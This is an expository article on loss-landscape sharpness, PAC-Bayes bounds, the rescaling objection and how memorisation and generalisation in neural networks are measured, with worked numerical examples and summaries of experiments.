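# Sharpness, flatness and the local learning coefficient as measures of generalisation and memorisation

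## Generalisation, memorisation and the loss landscape

The sharpness of a trained neural network is how quickly its training loss rises when its parameters change slightly; flatness is low sharpness. Researchers have long thought that a flat network should do better on new data than a sharp one, and they have based a family of measures on that idea. The local learning coefficient (LLC), from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, describes the loss landscape around the trained parameters by volume instead of curvature. Researchers use these measures to predict how well a network will do on data outside its training set and to find out whether it has memorised particular training items.

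### The loss landscape

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute an output from an input. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples.

Suppose a model with a single parameter $w$ predicts $y$ as $wx$ and has two training examples, $x=1$ with $y=2$ and $x=2$ with $y=4$. Its loss, the average squared error, is $2.5(w-2)^2$. The graph of the loss against $w$ is a bowl whose lowest point, or minimum, is at $w=2$, where the loss is zero. At $w=3$ the slope is 5. Gradient descent, the basic training method, takes a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ moves from 3 to 2.5, and further steps bring it closer to 2.

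With two parameters, the curve becomes a surface. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, part of an online textbook, uses the function $0.1x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, whose graph is a long, narrow valley with its bottom at the origin. Its gradient, the list of slopes for each parameter, is $(0.2x_1, 4x_2)$. Moving one unit from the bottom raises the loss by 0.1 along the first axis and by 2 along the second.

At the bottom the gradient is zero, however narrow the valley, so the width has to come from second derivatives. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives for every pair of parameters. In the example it has 0.2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every Hessian comes with a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each has a number, its eigenvalue, that gives the curvature in that direction. Grosse and Ba, in *Lectures 7–8*, of a University of Toronto course, give the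 approximation that connects these quantities to the loss. For a step of length $t$ from parameters $\theta$ in a direction $v$ of length one,

$$L(\theta + tv) \approx L(\theta) + t\,\nabla L(\theta)^\top v + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\, v^\top H(\theta)\, v .$$

At a minimum of the loss, the first-order term is zero, and a step of length $t$ along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\lambda t^2/2$. The loss therefore rises steeply in directions with large eigenvalues and stays nearly flat in directions with small ones.

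The loss landscape of a real network is the same object with millions or billions of parameters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes it as a high-dimensional surface with hills and valleys, and illustrates it with a two-dimensional section. Work such as *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) made pictures of these landscapes popular, but a surface plot can show only two of the millions of directions. The full Hessian is also too large to write out, since for 10 million parameters it would have $10^{14}$ entries. Software instead finds the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by chosen vectors. This still takes a lot of computation, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) puts the typical size of the networks in existing studies at around 10 million parameters.

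Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found a large bulk of eigenvalues close to zero and a few outliers far from it. Adding parameters with the data held fixed scaled the bulk, while changing the data, for instance by adding clusters, affected only the outliers. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) still starts from this division. The loss around a trained network is therefore nothing like a round bowl, since it is nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few, and Sagun and colleagues warn that talk of wide and narrow basins may mislead. A zero eigenvalue is also ambiguous, because the curvature is zero both at the minimum of $w^4$, where the loss rises on either side, and on a perfectly flat floor, where it stays constant. The LLC can distinguish such cases.

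### Three things a measure might predict

"Generalisation" can refer to at least three quantities. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the true risk of a classifier as the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example, and its empirical error as the share of training examples it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Nobody can compute the true risk, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training.

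The gap between training and test error does not measure how low either error is. A network that is wrong on 40% of its training data and 41% of the test data has a tiny gap but is a poor classifier. Models with very different test errors can also have nearly the same gap. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained language models on three collections of text and measured how often they correctly predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). Average accuracy on held-out text was 27.9%, 31.1% and 49.6%, and training accuracy was higher by 16.3, 16.5 and 16.8 percentage points. The texts differ in difficulty, so these figures do not show which model is better, but a measure that tracked the gap perfectly would hardly distinguish the three, while one that tracked test error would put the third far ahead. When every network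 fits its training data perfectly, the gap equals the test error and this problem disappears.

Papers also define "generalization error" differently. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) uses it for the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, whereas *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a systematic review of memorisation research, uses it for the expected loss itself.

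Out-of-distribution error is the error on data from a different source, such as sketches for a classifier trained on photographs. The definitions of true risk and gap assume that training and new examples come independently from one distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Without this assumption, a low test error does not guarantee a low error on new data. A sharpness measure computed on the photographs contains no information about which sketches the classifier will be given, so any claim that it predicts out-of-distribution error needs separate evidence.

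### Random labels

We can infer little about generalisation, memorisation or the loss landscape from low training loss. In the standard demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with random ones. They then trained the same architectures with the same settings as on the true labels. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation.

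| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 1.65 million parameters | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, 1.39 million parameters | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor. When the experimenters corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit all the training labels, and test error rose towards chance level as the fraction grew.

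Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a comparable capacity to memorise arbitrary data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the transformers it tested store between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter, and that every model with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely.

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the class of functions a network can reach is simple. A class that can fit random labels is not simple, so researchers turned to properties of the particular solution that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links properties such as small weights or a short description to generalisation, and that the word "simplicity" has been used in place of one. Flatness is also a property of one solution, so much of the case for it rests on experiments.

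### Three senses of memorisation

In the simplest sense, memorisation means fitting a mislabelled example. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", nothing in the other photographs supports that label, so a network that outputs "truck" must have stored it. Experimenters like this definition because they can flip labels themselves and know exactly which examples are memorised.

Counterfactual memorisation is a broader notion that also covers correctly labelled examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for a training example as the probability that the network classifies it correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. If 95 of 100 networks trained with a photograph classify it correctly, and 15 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.80. Removing examples one at a time would take millions of training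 runs for a set of 50,000, so Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand networks on random subsets, each with 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with each example to those trained without it.

About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual images. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Memorisation in this sense can therefore aid generalisation, because a rare training image may be the only one that helps the model classify a rare test image.

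Verbatim reproduction, as a measure of memorisation, applies to models that generate text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants. In the most common, someone gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. A match can overstate memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. For comparable passages written after training ended, the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from the text being predictable. With 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and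 0.04%. Verbatim reproduction can also miss memorised text. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

A passage can be high in verbatim memorisation but low in counterfactual memorisation. If it occurs in a thousand training documents, a model can easily reproduce it word for word, but removing one copy has little effect. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between counterfactual memorisation and the number of near-duplicates. A claim that a measure "detects memorisation" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind.

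Grokking is good test performance that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. In the original example, from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps but took about 1,000,000 to reach near-perfect validation accuracy. The delay depends on model size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that smaller transformers often generalised with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training set.

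### Rank correlation and AUROC

Studies of whole networks usually report a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, not their sizes. Suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 5 and 40, and generalisation gaps of 4, 3, 8 and 9 points. The sharpness ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the gap ranks are 2, 1, 3, 4. Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference in rank and $n$ the number of networks, which gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of networks. Five of the six pairs have the same order on both lists and one is reversed, which gives $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Both coefficients would stay the same if the sharpest network had sharpness 4,000, and both range from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones.

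Detectors of memorised examples need a different metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen memorised example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-memorised one. If a detector gives two memorised examples scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three others 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the memorised example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

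A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in an audit when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are memorised, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its AUROC may well exceed 0.9, yet it produces 990 false positives and only 80 true ones. Cooper and colleagues note that memorisation researchers prefer a low false-positive rate for this kind of reason, even if it means missing cases, because they regard overclaiming as the worse mistake.

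### Two questions

Studies of whether the shape of the loss landscape predicts generalisation compare whole networks. They give each network one number for its sharpness or its LLC and one for its generalisation gap or test error, then test how well the two correlate across many networks. Using LLC estimates to identify memorisation in an audit often requires results for single examples, because the auditor has one network and wants to know which training items it has stored. Usynin and colleagues make a related point against older work that equated memorisation with the generalisation gap. The gap is an average, so it cannot be used to identify individual memorised items.

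The same difficulty affects curvature. The training loss is the mean of the losses on all the examples, so its Hessian is the mean of their Hessians. If the loss on one example out of 50,000 has a curvature of 1,000 in some direction and the losses on all the others have none, the training loss has a curvature of 0.02 in that direction.

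## How sharpness is measured and why flat minima were expected to generalise

### Four measures

Researchers use "sharpness" for several quantities. The table gives the four standard ones for a network with training loss $L$, trained parameters $\theta$ and Hessian $H$. Two describe the curvature at $\theta$, and the other two measure how much adding a perturbation $\epsilon$ to the parameters raises the loss. The last column gives their values at the minimum of the loss $0.1x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, whose Hessian is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 4, using $\rho = \sigma = 0.1$.

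| Measure | Definition | Value in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ | 4 |
| Trace | $\operatorname{tr}(H) = \sum_i H_{ii} = \sum_i \lambda_i$ | 4.2 |
| Worst-case rise within radius $\rho$ | $\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta)$ | 0.02 |
| Average rise under Gaussian noise | $\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta)$ | 0.021 |

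The worst perturbation of length 0.1 points along the steep axis and raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The average rise follows from the second-order approximation of the loss. The noise has mean zero, so the gradient term averages to zero, even away from a minimum. The noise on different parameters is independent, so $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i\epsilon_j]$ is $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and zero otherwise, and only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

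$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i\epsilon_j] = \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

In the valley this gives $0.005 \times 4.2 = 0.021$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

The average is higher than the worst case because $\sigma$ is the noise on each parameter, so noise on $d$ parameters has a typical length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 0.14 in the valley. Within a radius of 0.14, the worst-case rise is 0.04. In a network with a million parameters, noise of only 0.001 per parameter has a length of about 1.

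The largest eigenvalue and the trace can also rank networks differently by sharpness. Suppose a network has ten eigenvalues of 100 and a million of 0.01, which is roughly the pattern Sagun and colleagues found, with a few outliers and a large bulk. The largest eigenvalue depends only on the outliers, but the bulk contributes 10,000 of the 11,000 in the trace.

For a quadratic loss, the size of the perturbation makes no real difference, since it only multiplies the curvature by a constant. Real losses are not quadratic, so the size can matter. At the minimum of $w^4$, for example, both Hessian measures are zero, but the worst-case rise is $\rho^4$ and the average rise is $3\sigma^4$. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Hessian measures with versions based on larger perturbations, scaling each perturbation to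 the size of the weight. They found that the size of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. Calling one network "flatter" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure and, for the two loss rises, the radius or noise level. All four measures also depend on how the network is parametrised.

Software can estimate the trace without writing out the Hessian by drawing a vector $v$ of random signs and computing $v^\top H v$, whose average over many draws is $\operatorname{tr}(H)$. Estimating the average rise requires only repeated evaluations of the loss with fresh noise. The worst-case rise is harder to estimate because a search may miss the worst perturbation and so give too low a value.

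### The description-length argument

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument for such regions starts from how precisely the weights must be specified.

Suppose a sender has to transmit a network's weights as bits. Each weight has a tolerance, which is how far it can move without appreciably changing the network's outputs. For each weight, the sender halves the interval of allowed values, writes a 1 or a 0 to show which half contains the weight, and repeats this on that half until the remaining interval fits within the tolerance. A weight between 0 and 1 takes about 3 bits if its tolerance is 1/8, and about 10 bits if its tolerance is 1/1,024. With tolerances $\Delta_i$, the whole network takes $-\sum_i \log_2 \Delta_i$ bits plus a constant, so a flat minimum,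 where the tolerances are large, has a short description. Flat minima should therefore do better on new data if networks with short descriptions are simple and simple networks overfit less. The second of these premises is the minimum description length principle.

The bit count is sound, but it does not match the usual measures of sharpness. If the loss may rise by at most $\delta$, the tolerance in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2\delta/\lambda}$, so quadrupling the curvature adds one bit. The total therefore depends on the product of the curvatures, which determines the volume of the low-loss region. The valley, with curvatures 4 and 0.2, has the same trace as a round bowl with curvatures 2.1 and 2.1, and a larger top eigenvalue, yet its minimum takes about 1.2 fewer bits to describe. The description-length argument thus favours minima with a large low-loss volume, and it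 supports the trace or the largest eigenvalue as a measure only to the extent that they track that volume.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged that whether simplicity leads to generalisation depends on which target functions are likely. If all were equally likely in advance, they wrote, no algorithm could expect to generalise better than one that merely reduces training error. They relied on the observation that real problems seem to favour simple solutions. In a shorter account, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, they listed two assumptions. Minima of the training error must lie close to weights that would be probable given all the data, and those probable regions must not themselves be sharp. The argument therefore assumes that the underlying problem has a flat solution. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to appeals to simplicity also applies to the step from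 simplicity to generalisation here.

There is some evidence that trained networks have short descriptions. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks can compress their training data even after counting the bits needed to encode their parameters. This answers the objection that a network with so many parameters cannot be simple, but it does not show that flatness makes it simple.

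Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tested a training method that added the bit count to the loss. One task was to classify noisy points after training on 200 of them, and the lowest possible error was 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, while ten trained with the new method were at most 0.25 points above it. In predicting the German stock index, the method scored about the same as weight decay, which penalises large weights, on quarterly data (43.6 against 43.5 on their profit-like score) and much higher on weekly data (21.3 against 13.0). These networks were tiny, with eight or nine hidden units for the stock index. The method also switched off unneeded units, leaving just one in the classification task, which was the optimal design, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of a smaller network.

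### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory provides an actual guarantee about error on new data, although for a randomised network. Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over parameters, and suppose the network draws its parameters afresh from $Q$ for each prediction. Let $\hat e(Q)$ be its expected error on the $m$ training examples and $e(Q)$ its expected error on new ones. Choose another distribution $P$, the prior, before seeing the training data. A simplified form of the theorem in Dziugaite and Roy (2017), *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every $Q$ satisfies

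$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The theorem's two main premises are that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution that also produces the new data, and that $P$ does not depend on those examples. The distribution $Q$ may depend on the training examples in any way.

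To introduce flatness, let $Q$ be the trained parameters $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $P$ be a fixed point $\theta_0$, such as the random starting parameters, plus noise of the same size. The divergence is then $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) sets out. A bound of this form holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Writing $L_{\text{new}}$ for the expected loss on new data, and adding and subtracting $L(\theta)$, gives

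$$\mathbb{E}\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta+\epsilon) \le L(\theta) + \underbrace{\big[\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta)\big]}_{\text{average rise}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2/2\sigma^2 + \ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}} .$$

The bracket is the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise, which is approximately $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/2$, and the square root contains the distance from the prior. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) concluded from this split that sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalisation, and that it has to be combined with a measure of weight size.

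To see how the terms trade off, suppose a network has zero training loss, a trace of 10 and a distance of 10 from the prior's centre, with $m = 55{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.025$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Average rise | Square-root term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

With little noise, sharpness adds little to the bound but the distance term is large, and with a lot of noise the reverse is true. The best $\sigma$ gives a bound of about 0.25. For a network ten times as sharp, with a trace of 100, the best bound is about 0.54. A network as flat as the original but three times as far from the prior's centre does almost as badly, at 0.52.

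The experimenter must therefore choose both the noise level and the prior, and flatness does not determine either. Choosing $\sigma$ after seeing the results violates the premise that $P$ is fixed in advance, since $P$ contains $\sigma$. Dziugaite and Roy dealt with this by specifying a grid of $\sigma$ values beforehand and dividing the failure probability $\delta$ among them, which loosens the bound slightly. They centred the prior on the network's random starting parameters and reported much better bounds than with a prior centred on zero.

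Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from each trained network, they adjusted the centre of $Q$ and a separate noise level for every weight to minimise the bound. Bounds based only on the number of parameters are useless for such networks, because they exceed 100% error. Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds between 16.1% and 22.3% for randomised networks whose test error was about 3.3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%, and the divergence from the prior was 201,131, compared with 5,144 for the same architecture trained on true labels.

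The result shows that networks trained on the true labels lay in large regions of good parameters, not far from where training began, and that this was enough to prove that they generalised. It does not show that the bound can rank networks by test error. Among the six trained on true labels, the one with the lowest bound (16.1%) tied for the highest test error before randomisation (1.8%), and the one with the lowest test error (1.3%) had the second-highest bound. However, the six test errors differ by at most half a percentage point, so this comparison is a weak test of the bound's ability to rank networks.

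The PAC-Bayes and description-length arguments rely on much the same quantity. When each weight has its own noise variance $s_i$, the divergence contains the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln s_i$. The standard deviation $\sqrt{s_i}$ corresponds to the tolerance $\Delta_i$, so this term is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count in other units. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, explains the whole divergence as the code length of the parameters when the prior is used as the code, and warns that simplicity is not guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the data and the architecture. PAC-Bayes improves on the older argument because it replaces the general preference for simplicity with a theorem and explicitly penalises a badly chosen prior.

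The theorem applies to the randomly perturbed network, but people normally use the unperturbed one. It also uses the average rise in loss rather than the worst-case rise. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) notes that the same framework gives bounds for worst-case perturbations, but that these are always looser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) derives a bound of this kind and introduces a training method that lowers the worst-case loss near the current weights.

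### Large and small batches

Interest in flat minima revived because of a practical problem in training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of training examples. Large batches are easier to divide among many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they often produced networks that did worse on new data.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training data. They used Adam, a common variant of SGD, and ran each setting from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. Their sharpness measure is a version of the worst-case rise. Each weight $\theta_i$ may move by up to $0.001(|\theta_i|+1)$, and the largest rise in loss that a short search finds is divided by $1 + L(\theta)$ and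 multiplied by 100.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
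| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the differences in test accuracy are mostly differences in generalisation. In all six pairs, the large-batch network was sharper and less accurate on the test data. But on MNIST the large batch raised sharpness about 170-fold and lowered test accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, whereas for the shallow CIFAR-100 network it raised sharpness ninefold and lowered test accuracy by 3.1 points. Six pairs from different tasks are too few to establish a correlation, but there is no sign in them that a larger increase in sharpness means a larger loss of accuracy.

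Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the parameters out of sharp minima, so training settles only in minima flat enough for the parameters to stay there despite the noise. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), saved a copy after each epoch, and started large-batch training from each copy. Training from the early copies still ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while training from later copies ended at flatter minima with better accuracy, as one would expect if small-batch training had found a flat region by then.

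The small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting parameters as the large-batch ones, which makes the results harder to explain with PAC-Bayes. If the prior is centred on the starting point, the small-batch networks' flatness lowers the bound but their distance raises it, so the bound does not clearly favour them. In the numerical example above, tripling the distance had about the same effect as increasing the trace tenfold.

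Increasing the batch size also reduces the number of updates per epoch. An epoch of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, contains about 195 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offers having fewer updates as a rival explanation for the drop in accuracy, and according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can remove the drop completely. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but a large-batch run can reach that point after far fewer updates than a small-batch run.

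The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is another confound. In the usual theory, the noise in SGD depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so going from 256 to 5,000 examples at the same learning rate reduces this ratio about twentyfold. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, varied the batch size with the learning rate fixed and then the learning rate with the batch size fixed. The noise had the predicted pattern across parameters, but its overall size did not match the ratio exactly. A large batch does not by itself make a network generalise badly. The survey describes networks trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, when the learning rate was raised in proportion to the batch size and increased gradually at the start of training.

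Keskar and colleagues' own appendix contains some of the strongest evidence against a simple link between sharpness and poor generalisation. They retrained the four convolutional networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, using both small and large batches. With large batches, the two deep networks now scored higher on the test data than with small batches (90.3% against 89.8%, and 65.9% against 63.1%), and the two shallow networks scored 1.1 and 1.5 points lower. Yet the large-batch networks still had sharpness values between 103 and 469, while the small-batch networks' values remained similar to the 9 to 30 measured without the altered images.

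## The rescaling objection and the measures built to meet it

Keskar and colleagues' large-batch networks could be sharp and still do well on test data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the more basic objection that anyone can make a trained network as sharp as they like without changing any of its outputs.

### Rescaling two layers

The argument relies on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ therefore multiplies its output by $\alpha$. If we multiply all the first-layer weights of a network with one hidden layer by $\alpha$ and divide all the second-layer weights by $\alpha$, the two changes cancel and the network still computes the same function. Its training loss, its test error and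 what it has memorised all stay the same. A change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged is called a reparametrisation.

The Hessian, however, does change. Rescaling divides second derivatives with respect to first-layer weights by $\alpha^2$, multiplies those with respect to second-layer weights by $\alpha^2$, and leaves the mixed ones unchanged. Unless the Hessian is zero, some choice of $\alpha$ makes its trace and largest eigenvalue exceed any given bound. A network that generalises well can therefore be rescaled to be sharper than any given network that generalises badly, while still computing the same function.

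The smallest example has two parameters. A model predicts $y$ as $uvx$ and has one training example, $x=1$ with $y=1$, so its loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Every point $(a, 1/a)$ is a minimum with zero loss, and all of these points give the same function. The Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1/a^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(H) = a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

The trace is 2 at $a=1$ and 100.01 at $a=10$. The loss is constant along the curve of minima, so one eigenvalue is always zero. The other equals the trace and also grows fiftyfold.

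The worst-case rise in loss grows in the same way. From $(10, 0.1)$, a perturbation of length 0.1 can set $v$ to zero, so that the model outputs zero for every input and the loss is 0.5. From $(1,1)$, the worst perturbation of that length raises the loss by only about 0.011. Dinh and colleagues apply the same step to real networks by shrinking one layer until a perturbation of the permitted size can set all its weights to zero. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as that of the best constant prediction.

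Volume fails in a different way, because it can be infinite. In the example, the region with loss below some small threshold is a strip along the curve $uv=1$. Its width at $u$ is proportional to $1/u$, so its area grows logarithmically without limit as the strip extends. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros. All such minima are therefore equally flat by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition. The LLC avoids this problem because it depends on how fast the volume within a bounded neighbourhood shrinks as the threshold falls.

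Looking at many eigenvalues instead of the largest does not help either. In a deep network, a suitable rescaling of the layers pushes nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues above any limit, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for a variant of Keskar and colleagues' measure that searches for the worst perturbation only within a random subspace.

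Changing a network's parameterisation can alter the curvature at a minimum, as rescaling does. If $\theta = g(\eta)$ for new parameters $\eta$, the Hessian at a minimum becomes $J^\top H J$, where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $g$. Setting $w = 10\eta$ multiplies the curvature by 100, and a non-linear $g$ can sharpen one minimum while flattening another. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, makes such a change by writing a weight vector as a length times a direction $v/\lVert v\rVert$. Doubling $v$ then leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by four.

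The PAC-Bayes bound still holds after rescaling. With a prior centred on zero, the squared distance from the prior in the two-parameter example is also $a^2+1/a^2$, so moving from $a=1$ to $a=10$ increases both the sharpness term and the distance term and loosens the bound. The bound still gives a guarantee for a flat network close to the prior's centre, but a network's sharpness does not imply that it generalises poorly. Dinh and colleagues accepted that the minima that standard training finds and that generalise well tend to be flatter, but argued that a definition of flatness has to specify the parametrisation.

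### Scaling perturbations to the weights

One remedy is to measure each perturbation relative to the weight it changes. In the example, let $u = a(1+s)$ and $v = (1+t)/a$, so that $s$ and $t$ are relative changes. The loss becomes $\tfrac12\big((1+s)(1+t)-1\big)^2$, which does not contain $a$. At $s = t = 0$, its Hessian with respect to $s$ and $t$ has 1 in every entry, so the trace is 2 for every $a$. Multiplying each diagonal entry of the original Hessian by the square of its weight and summing gives the same trace, $a^2\cdot\tfrac{1}{a^2} + \tfrac{1}{a^2}\cdot a^2 = 2$.

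Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, applied this idea to the worst-case rise and named the result adaptive sharpness:

$$\max_{\lVert T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta), \qquad T_\theta = \operatorname{diag}(|\theta_1|,\dots,|\theta_k|).$$

Each weight may move in proportion to its size, which makes the measure invariant to rescaling. A rescaling multiplies each weight and its permitted perturbation by the same factor, so each perturbation before the rescaling corresponds to exactly one after it, with the same loss.

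This removes the rescaling of whole layers and of single neurons, where one multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden neuron in a shallow network has its own continuous rescaling, whereas swapping neurons produces only separate copies. Swaps only reorder the parameters, so they do not affect the standard sharpness measures.

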